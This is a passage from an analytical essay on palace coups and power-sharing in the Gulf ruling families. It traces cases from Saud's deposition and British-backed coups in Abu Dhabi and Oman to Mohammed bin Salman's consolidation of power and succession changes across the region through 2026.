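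Lippman (2013), in *Transition in Qatar*, writes that the rivalry between Saud and Faisal held back Saudi Arabia's development for years. He adds that Faisal, after winning, recombined the posts of king and prime minister. The princes had separated those posts to restrain Saud, but they did not insist on the same restraint for Faisal.

Faisal bin Musaid shot his uncle, King Faisal, dead at a reception on 25 March 1975. Nobody has established his motive for certain, and the government concluded that he had acted alone. Crown Prince Khalid became king the same day, and the killer was beheaded that June. The murder gave no rival prince a chance to take the throne, because Khalid had been the known heir for ten years and the same brothers still commanded the armed forces.

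### Abu Dhabi and Oman: coups with British help

Britain's treaties with the sheikhdoms of the lower Gulf mainly covered their foreign relations, but Smith (2024), in *An Empire of Influence?*, explains that Britain was also prepared to intervene in their internal affairs, especially once Gulf oil had become vital to it after 1945. Bradshaw and Curtis (2022), in *Persian Gulf coups misrepresented*, describe an unwritten British policy of overthrowing rulers who broke their treaty commitments, failed to develop their states or refused advice. They hold the Foreign Office responsible for the coups in Sharjah in 1965, Abu Dhabi in 1966 and Oman in 1970.

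Sheikh Shakhbut had ruled Abu Dhabi since 1928. Oil exports began in 1962, but he spent little of the money, and his relatives grew impatient. On 6 August 1966 his brother Zayed replaced him. Historydraft's *Zayed bin Sultan Al Nahyan*, a short online history, reports that the family supported the change unanimously. A British official, Glen Balfour-Paul, told Shakhbut that both his family and Britain wanted him to go. Shakhbut finally agreed. The Trucial Oman Scouts, a local force under British officers, escorted him out, and he left for Bahrain without bloodshed.

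According to the online article *1966 Dhabyani coup d'état*, British officials had also considered removing Shakhbut by having a naval detachment intercept a yacht he was on with Prince Rainier of Monaco. They dropped the idea because the government could not have defended such direct involvement in the House of Commons. The family's consent in August probably mattered to Britain for this reason, since it allowed officials to present the removal as the decision of the Al Nahyan.

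Sultan Said bin Taimur ruled Oman from 1932 to 1970 and kept his relatives out of government. *Securing Oman for Development* (Anglim, 2023) describes a poor country of a million people with two small hospitals. A communist-backed insurgency was growing in the southern province of Dhofar. In *Defense Sales and British Security Assistance to Oman, 1975–81*, Gardner writes that British officers in Oman were frustrated that Said could not contain it. Gardner thinks Said's son Qaboos would not have become ruler in 1970 without British support.

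Sultan Said's son Qaboos had very little power of his own. He was under house arrest in Salalah, the southern town where the sultan lived, and British officials reached him through voice messages hidden on music cassettes, according to Wikipedia's *1970 Omani coup d'état*. British officers commanded the army that would normally have protected the sultan.

The plans for the coup covered failure as well as success. AGDA's *Muscat and Oman*, a digital archive's description of a British file from 1970, lists instructions that Colonel Hugh Oldman, who ran the sultan's defence department, gave to the commander of the army. If the coup succeeded, the commander was to help Qaboos take over as the lawful successor. If it failed, he was to help Qaboos recapture Salalah and depose the sultan anyway. British officials wanted the royal family to elect Qaboos, but only after soldiers had decided the outcome,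 and they planned to cut all communications until the family had done so.

On 6 July British television broadcast an item about rumours of a palace coup in Oman. The coup went ahead seventeen days later. In his memoir, *Coup D'état Oman*, Ray Kane, a company commander in the sultan's Desert Regiment, recounts being ordered to storm the palace and take Sultan Said alive if possible. *The Sultan, the Imam and the Question of Oman* (Marriott, 2020) describes soldiers chasing Said through the building until he barricaded himself in a room. They threatened to burn him out with a phosphorus grenade. Said, who had four bullet wounds, surrendered and signed his abdication.

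Said's refusal to share power may have protected him from his relatives for 38 years, since none of them had troops. But it also left them unable to defend him and with little reason to try, so he had nobody else to turn to once the British officers changed sides.

### Qatar, 1972, 1995 and 1996

Emir Ahmad bin Ali of Qatar took a quarter of the country's oil income for himself, according to the Washington Institute, an American research centre. He spent much of his time abroad while his cousin Khalifa bin Hamad ran the government as prime minister. Leading members of the family had recognised Khalifa as heir in 1960, but he had reason to fear that Ahmad would prefer his own son. On 22 February 1972, while Ahmad was hunting in Iran, Khalifa took power with the support of much of the family.

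The date may be significant because British protection had ended less than six months earlier in Qatar and less than three months earlier in Sharjah, where the former ruler had just tried to retake the throne. Britain had organised some coups in the Gulf, but its presence may also have discouraged others.

Khalifa had gained the throne partly because relatives thought he had been promised it. In 1977 he disappointed his brother Suhaim by naming his own son, Hamad, as heir. By 1992, in Kéchichian's account, Hamad controlled every part of the government except the finance ministry. He took the throne on 27 June 1995, while his father was in Switzerland. Kéchichian reports that leading family members supported Hamad and that he was much more popular than his father.

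Kéchichian presents Hamad as a reformer whose slow-moving father, Khalifa, was holding him back. That may be true, but Hamad had other reasons to act. Although he already ran the army and most ministries, Khalifa could dismiss him at any time and still controlled a great deal of money.

Khalifa did not accept his removal. Other Gulf governments received him with honour in their capitals, and in February 1996 his supporters attempted a counter-coup, which failed. Khalaf writes that the authorities arrested scores of plotters and sympathisers in the armed forces and the ruling family. Hamad's government also sued in foreign courts over funds that his father controlled abroad, and the two sides later settled. Khalifa returned to Qatar in 2004 and died in 2016.

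Hamad shared some of his new power with his family by making his younger brother Abdullah prime minister. But he also reduced the family's say over who would rule next. Until then, would-be successors had looked for support among their relatives, who made demands in return. Oxford Analytica's *Gulf monarchies may update power structures* describes how Hamad changed the constitution to take control of the succession away from a family council. The change made it harder for anyone else to come to power with relatives' support, as Hamad had.

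Hamad was 61 when he handed the throne to Tamim in 2013. Lippman notes that Arab rulers rarely leave while in good health and facing no serious opposition, although Kéchichian mentions that Hamad had recurrent health problems. By leaving early, Hamad could supervise the handover. He also spared Tamim the kind of wait for the throne that he himself had cut short.

### Sharjah, 1965 to 1990

The Al Qasimi, the ruling family of Sharjah, one of the smaller emirates, have had the most violent record since 1950. In June 1965 Britain removed Sheikh Saqr bin Sultan, who had welcomed Arab League development aid against British wishes, and his cousin Khalid replaced him. AGDA's *Internal political situation*, which describes a British file on the case, mentions Saqr's deportation and his accusations against Britain. Officials also tried to get better publicity after hostile coverage in the Arab press.

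In January 1972, less than two months after the UAE was founded, Saqr returned with a small group of armed men and seized the palace, killing Khalid, the ruler. Troops of the new federation surrounded the building and Saqr surrendered. He had no chance of ruling, because neither the family nor the other emirates would accept him. Khalid's brother Sultan became ruler and faced no serious challenge for the next fifteen years.

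In June 1987, while Sharjah's ruler, Sultan, was in England, his brother Abdulaziz, who commanded the emirate's guard, announced that Sultan had abdicated. He also blamed Sultan for Sharjah's heavy debts. Sultan denied abdicating and went to Dubai, whose rulers supported him. By many accounts, Abu Dhabi at first leaned towards Abdulaziz.

The quarrel now concerned the whole federation, because if a ruler could lose his seat on the Federal Supreme Council to a brother with a few hundred guardsmen, the other six rulers had reason to worry about their own brothers. The council restored Sultan after six days but made Abdulaziz crown prince. Kéchichian credits the federation's president, Sheikh Zayed, with handling the affair masterfully. The compromise was an obvious one, since each brother got something and neither had to be defeated by force.

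The arrangement ended in 1990, when Sultan dismissed his brother Abdulaziz as crown prince. The council had given Abdulaziz the title but had not found a way to stop Sultan from removing him once the emergency was over.

Sultan then chose Ahmad bin Sultan as his heir, from the branch of the family that had lost the throne in 1965. Ahmad was a younger brother of Saqr, whose attack had killed Sultan's brother. Kéchichian describes the choice as an effort to reconcile the two branches, though many thought the appointment was temporary and that Sultan was preparing his own son for the post. After that son died in 1999, Sultan chose a cousin, who was also his wife's brother.

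### Family consent and armed force

One common explanation of these coups is that a challenger needs either the family's consent or control of the palace guard. The cases allow a rough test.

| Attempt | Broad family support beforehand | Control of the main armed force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, 1964 | Yes | Yes | Challenger became ruler |
| Sharjah, 1965 | Yes, by the British account | No, but Britain provided it | Challenger became ruler |
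| Abu Dhabi, 1966 | Yes | No, but Britain provided it | Challenger became ruler |
| Oman, 1970 | No | No, but Britain provided it | Challenger became ruler |
| Sharjah, January 1972 | No | No | Ruler died; challenger went to prison |
| Qatar, February 1972 | Yes | Yes | Challenger became ruler |
| Saudi Arabia, 1975 | No | No | King died; killer executed |
| Sharjah, 1987 | Disputed | Yes | Ruler returned after six days |
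| Qatar, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Challenger became ruler |
| Qatar, 1996 | No | No | Attempt failed |

All six men who took a throne and kept it had an effective armed force on their side. Five also had broad family support, and the sixth had Britain's backing. Abdulaziz is the only challenger who controlled the local force without clear support from his family or a foreign protector, and he lost. This suggests that a guard is enough to take a palace, but a new ruler also needs other people to recognise him to keep the throne.

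The table probably makes failure look rarer than it was, because most plots that a ruler discovered early, or that relatives abandoned for lack of support, left no public record. Family support is also easy to exaggerate afterwards, because every prince has an incentive to say he backed the winner all along.

Scholars disagree about how much foreign powers mattered. Kéchichian argues that outsiders have had much less success in manipulating Gulf successions than people assume. Bradshaw and Curtis describe three coups in five years that the British Foreign Office orchestrated. Their evidence seriously weakens his claim for the 1960s, and half of the six successful challengers depended on British-led troops. His view fits the later cases better. For example, no foreign army installed Hamad in Qatar in 1995, and his father did not return to power despite the sympathy of neighbouring rulers.

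These British coups are weak evidence about how families restrain their rulers. In Abu Dhabi, relatives wanted Shakhbut to go but apparently did not remove him until Britain acted. In Oman, the family had almost no part in the decision. Outside the three cases that Britain organised, relatives removed or killed only five rulers in 75 years, and two of the five were murdered by men who did not gain the throne.

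### What happened to the losers

The six rulers who survived their removal all seem to have died of natural causes. Shakhbut went home to Abu Dhabi after some years in exile and lived under his brother's rule until 1989. Said's own soldiers had shot at him on his son's behalf. He moved into the Dorchester, one of London's most expensive hotels. British officials had chosen it in advance, according to Al-Bab's *A very British coup* (2009), a report on a BBC radio programme about the coup.

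This gentleness is recent in some of the families. Shakhbut's predecessors in the 1920s had killed each other. His mother is said to have made her sons swear never to use violence against one another, which may be one reason Zayed waited so long to depose Shakhbut and treated him so well. Oil income must have helped too, since a poor sheikh could hardly have supported a deposed brother for twenty years.

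The prospect of a comfortable exile gives a ruler less reason to fight to the end, but exile also leaves him free to try again. Of the six survivors, Saqr returned with armed men, and his successor was killed in the attempt. Khalifa's supporters attempted a counter-coup. Saud moved to Cairo for a time and broadcast against Faisal with Nasser's help. None of the three regained his throne. A family that spares its deposed rulers therefore has to accept some risk or persuade foreign governments not to help them.

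People who were not rulers received much less mercy. The state publicly executed King Faisal's killer, even though he was a prince. Qatari courts sentenced some of the 1996 plotters to death and others to long prison terms, but the former emir they had acted for came home eight years after the plot. An officer who joins a coup cannot expect the leniency that the family shows its own former rulers, which should make officers harder to recruit.

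### Coups as a failure of sharing, and as its enforcement

A palace coup can suggest that a family has failed to share power. If Saud and Faisal had kept to their 1958 bargain, the princes would not have needed to depose Saud. Their quarrel lasted six years and brought two royal forces close to fighting each other. Some rulers who took power in coups then shared less of it than their predecessors had. Qaboos kept Oman's main ministries for himself, and Hamad restricted Qatar's throne to his own descendants.

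The same events can also be read as a family enforcing its bargain. In Svolik's model, power-sharing depends on the threat that relatives will remove a ruler who breaks his word. If they never removed even a ruler who had plainly done so, later rulers would have no reason to believe the threat. Saud had given his sons posts that his brothers wanted, and Shakhbut had kept the oil money from relatives who wanted to spend it. Their successors could learn from their removal what the family would not tolerate.

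Evidence for this second reading would be that the ruler had stopped sharing power, that a broad group of relatives acted against him, and that the next ruler shared more. Saudi Arabia in 1964 fits all three fairly well. Faisal took back the post of prime minister, but for the rest of his reign and long afterwards his brothers kept the ministries and forces he had given them. Abu Dhabi in 1966 comes close, since Zayed spent freely and gave posts to his cousins, but Britain did much of the enforcing there.

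Qatar fits the idea less well. Members of the ruling family supported the removal of two emirs they disliked, but they could not stop either successor from narrowing the succession by making his own son heir. Oman is a poor test of the idea because Said had no power-sharing bargain with his family to break.

The winners have shaped the record in all these cases, and they rarely describe the ruler they overthrew as competent. British officials falsely claimed that Qaboos had planned the coup in Oman himself, partly to make the new sultan look more legitimate. Said and Shakhbut may have ruled as badly as their critics claimed, but a prince who wanted the throne for himself would have made the same complaints about a good ruler.

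Even if coups correct bad rulers, they do so slowly. Said and Shakhbut each reigned for 38 years. Since 1975, families have also tended to leave a failing ruler on the throne and give his work to someone else. Sheikh Khalifa of Abu Dhabi, president of the UAE, had a stroke in 2014 that left him largely incapacitated. His half-brother Mohamed ran the country, and Khalifa kept his titles until he died in 2022. This is less dangerous than a coup, and the Saudi princes tried something similar with Saud before they deposed him. The arrangement is easier when the ruler is sick, because he is unlikely to demand his powers back.

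The near-disappearance of coups since 1975 could mean that power-sharing has worked better. Relatives with ministries and fortunes have more to lose, and rulers may have learned not to provoke them. But coups would also disappear if rulers had become established autocrats, too strong for their relatives to challenge. Peaceful reigns alone therefore don't show whether relatives are satisfied or afraid.

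## From family rule to rule by one branch

Since 2015, King Salman of Saudi Arabia and his son Mohammed bin Salman have removed most of the princes who could have stopped them. The Al Saud still rule, but senior princes from different branches of the family, each descended from one of the founder's sons, no longer divide control of the armed forces among themselves.

For about forty years before Salman, no Saudi king ruled alone. *A Fourth Saudi State* (Steinberg, 2026) describes an informal group of a dozen or more princes who made the most important decisions by consensus after King Faisal died in 1975. The group included the king, the crown prince, the brothers who held the main ministries and a few influential grandsons of the founder, especially Faisal's sons.

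This arrangement worked badly once the princes grew old. Abdullah was about 80 when he became king in 2005, and later he was often too ill to act, which delayed the many decisions that needed his agreement. Other elderly princes held on to their posts because they hoped to secure the throne for themselves or their sons. Crown princes Sultan and Nayef died in 2011 and 2012. When Salman became king at 79, most of the brothers who might have restrained him were dead or retired. Their sons had inherited some of the ministries but lacked their fathers' seniority.

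### From Salman's accession to June 2017

Salman became king in January 2015. Within days he made Mohammed bin Salman, then 29, minister of defence, head of the royal court and chairman of a new economic council. The council was formally a committee of the cabinet, but Steinberg writes that it controlled the economic ministries. By the spring the prince also controlled the state oil company Aramco and the sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund.

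The custom of spreading such posts among the branches had been a safeguard, but only the princes could enforce it. Few had an immediate reason to try. Muqrin, the founder's youngest son, became crown prince. Mohammed bin Nayef, a nephew of the king, became deputy crown prince and stayed interior minister. Mutaib, a son of King Abdullah, kept the National Guard. Salman dismissed two of Mutaib's brothers as governors of Riyadh and Mecca, but they commanded no troops.

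In April Salman replaced Muqrin with bin Nayef as crown prince and made his own son deputy crown prince. Abdullah had declared that nobody could change Muqrin's appointment, but he was dead and could not enforce it. Muqrin had no full brothers and no armed force. Bin Nayef was the prince best placed to defend him, but he gained Muqrin's title from the change.

In the coalition game, a player refuses to join an expulsion if he would be expelled next. Bin Nayef accepted his promotion even though he was the next to be expelled. He may have trusted his ministry to protect him, or thought refusing the promotion was more dangerous than accepting it.

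Mohammed bin Salman, the deputy crown prince, now had good reason to try to become crown prince before his father, King Salman, died. Hodson (2015), in *Not a Saudi Succession Crisis*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that his position might not outlast his father's reign. His power would probably shrink if Mohammed bin Nayef became king, because the new king could replace him as easily as Salman had replaced Muqrin.

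Mohammed bin Salman and his father, King Salman, weakened Mohammed bin Nayef before they removed him. Kristin Diwan traces the steps in AGSI's *Mohammed bin Salman is the Future of Saudi Arabia*. When bin Nayef became crown prince, he lost the separate court that earlier crown princes had used to hand out patronage. In April 2016 the religious police, whom his interior ministry supervised, lost the power to arrest people. In April and May 2017 the king set up two new security centres under the royal court, and in June he removed the public prosecutors from the interior ministry's control.

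None of these losses alone would have justified a rebellion, and each made a later rebellion less likely to succeed. This is how rulers become established autocrats in Svolik's model, except that here the king's son gained most of the power.

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and three allies imposed a blockade on Qatar. Bin Nayef is said to have opposed it and to have opened a secret channel to the Qatari emir, which gave his cousin Mohammed bin Salman an argument against him. In Steinberg's account, the king summoned bin Nayef to his palace in Mecca, where a follower of Mohammed bin Salman demanded his resignation. Bin Nayef refused at first. His captors reportedly held him overnight without his medicine for diabetes and high blood pressure. In the morning he gave in and swore allegiance to his cousin on camera.

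### Why nobody rescued Mohammed bin Nayef

At the start of June, three princes controlled armed forces: Mohammed bin Salman through the defence ministry, bin Nayef through the interior ministry, and Mutaib through the National Guard. In the simplest version of the coalition game, Mutaib should have protected bin Nayef, because Mutaib would be the obvious next target. He lost the Guard less than five months after bin Nayef's removal.

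But the game leaves out King Salman, who could dismiss any of the three by decree. Mutaib would therefore have had to defy the king, not just a younger cousin. He also had little time to act. Diwan writes that the Saudi public slept through the change and woke to carefully staged pictures of bin Nayef giving his allegiance. By then, a prince who objected would have been trying to restore a man who had just publicly stepped down.

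Other relatives stood to gain by staying quiet. Younger princes received deputy posts in ministries and provincial governments. The interior ministry went to bin Nayef's 33-year-old nephew, Abdulaziz bin Saud, whose father remained governor of the Eastern Province. Bin Nayef had no sons, so even without him his closest relatives could keep much of what their branch had held, but they would have risked all of it by fighting for him.

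The bin Nayef branch kept the interior ministry, but it gave them less power than before. The new minister had spent the previous six months working under Mohammed bin Salman. In July the king transferred the special forces, domestic intelligence and counter-terrorism from the ministry to a new Presidency of State Security, which reported to the royal court. These were the parts of the ministry that would have mattered most in a fight within the family.

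### The promise of 2017

When King Salman made his son Mohammed crown prince, he also offered the wider family a promise by amending the Basic Law, which is the closest thing the kingdom has to a constitution. The amendment requires future kings and their crown princes to come from different branches of the family. It exempted Salman and Mohammed, but if Mohammed became king, he would have to choose an heir from another branch, so he could not choose a brother or a son.

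AGSI calls this an apparent concession to princes who feared exclusion and says it may have helped win their consent. Diwan thought that if it held, two branches might come to alternate on the throne, as they long did in Kuwait. A son of Mohammed bin Salman could then still become king, but only after a king from another branch had chosen him as heir.

Brown is sceptical because "amendments can be amended." He thinks Saudi constitutional texts record what a king wants at a particular time, while Kuwait's constitution at least came with a parliament that could come to act independently.

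This is a nearly pure case of the commitment problem. The princes consented in 2017 but would receive their reward only when Mohammed bin Salman was king and named his heir, perhaps many years later. By then he would no longer need their consent. The promise would have been more credible if the king had named the next heir immediately or left another branch in command of an army.

### The National Guard and the Ritz-Carlton

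In early November 2017 the king dismissed Mutaib and gave the National Guard to a loyal follower of the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. At the same time, the authorities detained about a dozen princes and some 200 businessmen, officials and officers in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel. The government called this a campaign against corruption. Steinberg reports that witnesses spoke of torture and that one detainee died. Detainees had to hand over money and property before they could leave. The crown prince later said the state had recovered about $100 billion, and Mutaib reportedly paid $1 billion.

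Two safeguards failed at once. The separate National Guard no longer protected Abdullah's side of the family, because Mutaib had no other commander to turn to after June. The prisoners' private fortunes did not protect them either, because a prince with his own companies did not need a monthly stipend from the king but still needed the state to respect his property.

Coordinated resistance had also become harder outside the family. In September the authorities had arrested preachers with millions of followers, along with academics and activists. A ruling by senior clerics had helped the princes depose King Saud in 1964, but by 2017 the crown prince was reducing the religious establishment's influence. His adviser Saud al-Qahtani was also expanding electronic surveillance to a level Steinberg calls unprecedented.

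Invented numbers illustrate how this affected a prince looking for allies. Suppose each man he approaches has an 80 per cent chance of joining him and a 20 per cent chance of reporting him to the court. A prince who has an army and needs only one partner then has an 80 per cent chance of forming a group without being betrayed, compared with 33 per cent for a prince who has no army and must recruit five officers. Better surveillance lowers both figures because the court may also overhear the men who agree.

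Steinberg says that the removal of bin Nayef and Mutaib amounted to a coup d'état. Salman remained king, so it was not a palace coup in the sense used here. But he and his son removed their relatives from power, roughly as those relatives might once have removed a king.

### The arrests of March 2020

Bin Nayef reappeared in public at the end of 2019. In March 2020 the authorities detained him again, along with Prince Ahmed bin Abdulaziz, the king's younger full brother. According to Ynetnews' *Trump’s support reinforces Saudi Crown Prince MbS’s hold on power*, many people had once thought either of them more likely to succeed Salman than his son. Some senior relatives are said to have proposed Ahmed as crown prince after 2015.

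While in London in 2018, Ahmed had criticised the leadership. He then came home despite warnings, reportedly because he thought his good relationship with King Salman would keep him safe. His arrest suggests that seniority and closeness to the king no longer protected anyone. According to Steinberg, nobody has seen either prince in public since.

The government reportedly accused the princes of planning a coup, while other sources thought they had only spoken badly of the crown prince within the family. If there was a plot, some princes tried to act together, but only after they had lost control of every armed force. If there was none, even complaining to relatives had become dangerous, and princes need such conversations to find out who else is unhappy before they can organise against a ruler.

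### Prime minister in 2022, and the decrees of 2026

In September 2022 Salman made his son Mohammed prime minister, a post that Saudi law normally gives to the king. The princes had used the post in 1958 and 1962 to take the government away from King Saud. A prime minister from another branch might have restrained Mohammed in the same way, but by 2022 no prince was strong enough to demand the job.

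The appointment changed little in practice, since he already ran the government. It may have been meant more to protect him in foreign courts than to change his position in the family. Two months later, the US government told a judge that, as a head of government, he was immune from a lawsuit over the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents had killed in Istanbul in 2018.

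The king's branch has continued to gain posts. In July 2026 King Salman dismissed the minister of industry and mineral resources and gave the ministry to Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, who kept his post as energy minister. Abdulaziz is the crown prince's older half-brother (Elkabany and Abushamala, 2026, *Saudi royal order reshuffles leadership over Industry and Mineral Resources Ministry*). In August he also became head of the government procurement authority, according to The National's *Saudi King reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026).

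The August decree that renewed the cabinet under the crown prince is less informative than it looks, because the cabinet was nearly four years old. Soomro (2026), in *Saudi Arabia King orders cabinet reshuffle*, explains that a cabinet's term may not exceed four years, after which the king must form it again by decree.

| Post | Holder at the start of 2015 | Holder in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | King Abdullah | Mohammed bin Salman |
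| Defence | Salman, then crown prince | Khalid bin Salman, the crown prince's full brother |
| Interior | Mohammed bin Nayef | Abdulaziz bin Saud, bin Nayef's nephew |
| Domestic intelligence and special forces | Interior ministry | Presidency of State Security, under the royal court |
| National Guard | Mutaib bin Abdullah | Abdullah bin Bandar, a cousin |
| Foreign affairs | Saud al-Faisal, son of King Faisal | Faisal bin Farhan, a distant relative |
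| Energy | Ali al-Naimi, a commoner | Abdulaziz bin Salman, the crown prince's half-brother |

Princes held all three sovereign ministries and the National Guard at both dates, so a count of royal ministers would not show the change. In 2015 Mutaib and bin Nayef had inherited their positions from fathers who had built them up over decades. The men in the right-hand column owe their positions to King Salman and his son.

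The crown prince has no deputy. He held that post himself until June 2017, and it appears to have stayed vacant through late 2026. An unnamed expert in LCRS Politica's *Rumours swirl over Saudi succession* calls this a "curious blindness". The expert argues that the strongest Saudi rulers always had brothers and cousins as lieutenants, and that settling the succession gives a ruler influence in the present.

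Leaving the deputy's post empty may be more deliberate than the expert thinks. A deputy would attract followers, and if the 2017 rule applied to him, he would have to come from another branch. The vacancy also leaves room to choose one of the crown prince's own sons, who are still young. But if Mohammed bin Salman died suddenly, the family would need to agree quickly on a replacement after years in which it had become dangerous for princes to discuss the succession.

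### Sons in the other monarchies

Qatar was the first to move to father-to-son succession, with Hamad bin Khalifa's constitution of 2004 and his abdication in 2013. The rest of the Al Thani could still be ministers, but they could no longer legally rule.

A foreign government might offer such relatives another way to power. In AGSI's *The New Rules of Monarchy in the Gulf*, Diwan describes an attempt during the 2017 blockade of Qatar. Newspapers in Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt promoted Al Thani princes who condemned the emir, Tamim. Saudi media praised one of them, Abdullah bin Ali, whose line had lost the throne in 1972, and a prominent columnist called for a government in exile. People in Qatar rallied around Tamim, at least in public. The emir's enemies had found candidates among his excluded relatives, but these princes had no forces or known following in Qatar.

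Abu Dhabi's ruler, Mohamed bin Zayed, treated his relatives more generously. He succeeded his half-brother in 2022, and under the older custom one of his own brothers might have expected to follow him. In March 2023 he instead made his eldest son, Khaled, crown prince of Abu Dhabi. On the same day, his brother Mansour became a vice president of the UAE, and two other brothers, Tahnoon and Hazza, became deputy rulers of Abu Dhabi.

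The Abu Dhabi arrangement is much closer to Herb's bargain than anything that happened in Riyadh in 2017. Mohamed's brothers lost a chance at the throne but received high office immediately, so they did not have to rely on a promise. Khaled had also been preparing for several years. AGSI lists his appointments to Abu Dhabi's executive council in 2019, its supreme economic council in 2020 and the board of its national oil company in 2021. It is unclear whether Mohamed could take the brothers' posts away, since he is not known to have tried.

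Bahrain has moved towards rule by one line, though not as far as Saudi Arabia. The crown prince has also been prime minister since 2020, but he got the post only because the king's uncle, whom the king had been unable or unwilling to remove, died in office. The Khawalid still command the armed forces.

When Oman adopted primogeniture in 2021, it also broke with the tradition of Ibadism, the branch of Islam to which its ruling family belongs. Ibadis traditionally prefer to choose leaders for their character and piety, and disapprove of hereditary rule.

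Kuwait also looked likely to move to rule by one branch. On 10 May 2024 Emir Mishal suspended parliament for up to four years, together with the constitutional articles on its powers. Diwan explains in AGSI's *With New Crown Prince Kuwait Bucks Gulf Succession Trends* that the emir accused parliament of interfering with his right to choose ministers and an heir. He was known to admire the speed of change in Saudi Arabia, and his sons Ahmed and Talal had begun to take a more public role. Many Kuwaitis expected him to name one of them as heir.

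On 1 June he instead chose Sabah Khaled, a former prime minister and foreign minister who was neither the son nor the grandson of an emir. He came from outside the Jaber and Salem branches, which had supplied every emir for more than a century. Diwan thinks the choice was a compromise that emerged from consultations with prominent relatives. Senior men of both branches publicly welcomed it.

So in Kuwait the emir removed the check from outside the family, while the one inside it seems to have survived. But an heir without a powerful branch behind him is also the safest for an emir, because he would struggle to organise a coup, so Mishal might have chosen the same man even if his relatives had been too weak to object.

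### Why rulers turned to their sons

Writing for AGSI in 2021, Diwan gave three reasons for the shift: the number of government posts had not kept up with the number of ambitious princes, the founding generation was dying out, and modern policy-making seemed to require a single centre of decision-making.

The shortage of posts explains why a ruler would stop trying to satisfy hundreds of cousins, but not why Salman removed bin Nayef and Mutaib, who already held two of the most important posts in the kingdom. Kuwait's ruling family faces a similar shortage but has so far chosen its heir differently.

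The dwindling number of the founder's sons mattered most in Saudi Arabia, where the throne soon had to pass to a grandson. Bin Nayef's appointment in 2015 had already solved that problem, since he was a grandson, so it cannot explain why he was replaced two years later. The change of generation may have made the choice of grandson more important, because the first one to become king would have a chance to keep the throne in his own branch for good. In Abu Dhabi, the older generation had not run out, as Mohamed bin Zayed passed over living brothers when he chose his heir.

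Centralised decision-making fits the timing better. Rule by consensus under Abdullah had been slow. Diwan notes that executive power has grown in the United States too, so Gulf rulers may be responding to pressures that are not unique to monarchies. But the demand for quick decisions favours having one ruler and has little bearing on who should succeed him. A king could centralise policy under a capable cousin. The argument for quick decisions also serves the interests of a prince who wants to sideline his relatives.

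Diwan warned in 2017 that concentrating power might amplify errors and leave ruling houses more isolated. The blockade of Qatar is a plausible example. Bin Nayef reportedly argued for diplomacy and lost his position the month the blockade began. Saudi Arabia lifted the blockade in January 2021, though Qatar had not accepted its main demands.

The simplest explanation may be that most rulers want their sons to succeed them and some became able to arrange it. Salman could because his strongest brothers had died and their heirs did not act together. Diwan's three reasons help explain why this opportunity arose when it did.

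### Personal rule or a smaller family bargain

Davidson's *From Sheikhs to Sultanism* (2021) tests whether Saudi Arabia and the UAE have become modern or "advanced" sultanates. The sociologist Max Weber used the term *sultanism* for an extreme kind of personal rule, in which a ruler treats the army and administration as his own instruments and tradition hardly restrains him.

Alshateri (2021), reviewing Davidson's *From Sheikhs to Sultanism*, points out that Davidson had earlier predicted that the Gulf monarchies would collapse within five years, and that they had since grown stronger. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it does not refute the later book, because sultanism concerns how power is divided inside a surviving family, not whether the family survives.

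Herb sees more continuity. In February 2026 he told The Arab Times (*The Gulf's shift away from oil is slow*, 2026) that younger leaders had come to power in many Gulf capitals but that "the basic institutions of rule remain" those of the mid-twentieth century. He was answering a general question about how Gulf political systems were adapting and did not discuss Mohammed bin Salman or power-sharing among relatives. His remark is compatible with Davidson's hypothesis, because a royal court and a cabinet that includes princes can remain in place when power passes from a dozen men to one.

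Evidence since 2015 suggests that Saudi Arabia is under personal rule. The king and his son dismissed and imprisoned an heir, the commander of a separate army and the king's brother, and no relative is known to have punished them for it. They have moved officials from outside the royal family just as easily. Anews' *Saudi king issues royal decrees reshuffling key ministerial, judicial posts* (2026) reported in February that Salman had replaced the investment minister and the public prosecutor on the same day.

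The crown prince may still have a narrower bargain with some of his relatives. Members of the bin Nayef branch have kept the interior ministry, and his brothers have accumulated large portfolios. Perhaps he needs them and could not drop them without trouble. But rulers also promote relatives because they trust them, and these posts would count as power-sharing only if they were hard for him to take back. Prince Abdulaziz's new ministry in July 2026 is not evidence of that, since its previous holder lost it so easily in the same decree.

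The label fits the UAE less well. Mohamed bin Zayed has dominated federal politics, but the other six emirates still have their own rulers, and his brothers had senior posts long before 2023. He may have reached something like a bargain with his brothers that largely excludes the cousins.

Even in Saudi Arabia there is some doubt, because Mohammed bin Salman has always had his father's authority behind him. Steinberg finds little evidence that the king has overruled his son. But a prince who resisted would have been disobeying a reigning king and son of the founder. Some princes may have submitted for that reason, and they might be less obedient to a cousin of their own generation.

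### What the next Saudi succession would show

If Salman dies and his son becomes king without trouble, that will be weak evidence of whether the family still shares power. The succession would go smoothly if the son ruled alone and had no rivals, but also if the family were content with him as its candidate.

His first choice of an heir would be more revealing. If he kept the 2017 rule, named a prince from another branch and let him build up a staff and a following, this would be good evidence that some bargain with the wider family had survived. If he named a weak or elderly cousin, he would comply with the rule while giving up little power. Amending the rule in favour of a son or brother would show that the concession had secured the family's consent but no longer bound the king. Leaving the post empty would keep the question open for years.

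The Allegiance Council is also worth watching. Its members have so far voted on candidates whom a reigning king had already made powerful. If a new king consulted them before announcing an heir and they rejected even one name, they would show more influence than they have since 2015.

The crown prince could also die before his father, who turns 91 at the end of 2026. Salman would then have to choose a new heir from his sons, nephews and a few surviving brothers, one of whom his government has detained. His other sons hold the defence and energy ministries, but a cousin of theirs commands the National Guard. The outcome would show whether Salman's branch could keep the power gathered since 2015 without Mohammed bin Salman.

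## How much of the survival does power-sharing explain?

The best evidence that sharing power kept the Gulf families on their thrones comes from monarchies that no longer exist. If power-sharing did keep them there, the Al Saud have been taking a serious risk since 2015.

### The monarchies that fell

All six Gulf monarchies in Herb's comparison have survived, but of the seven monarchies whose kings governed mostly through people outside the royal family, only Jordan and Morocco remain. Army officers overthrew the kings of Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1958 and Libya in 1969. The king's cousin abolished the Afghan monarchy in 1973, and a revolution drove out the shah of Iran in 1979.

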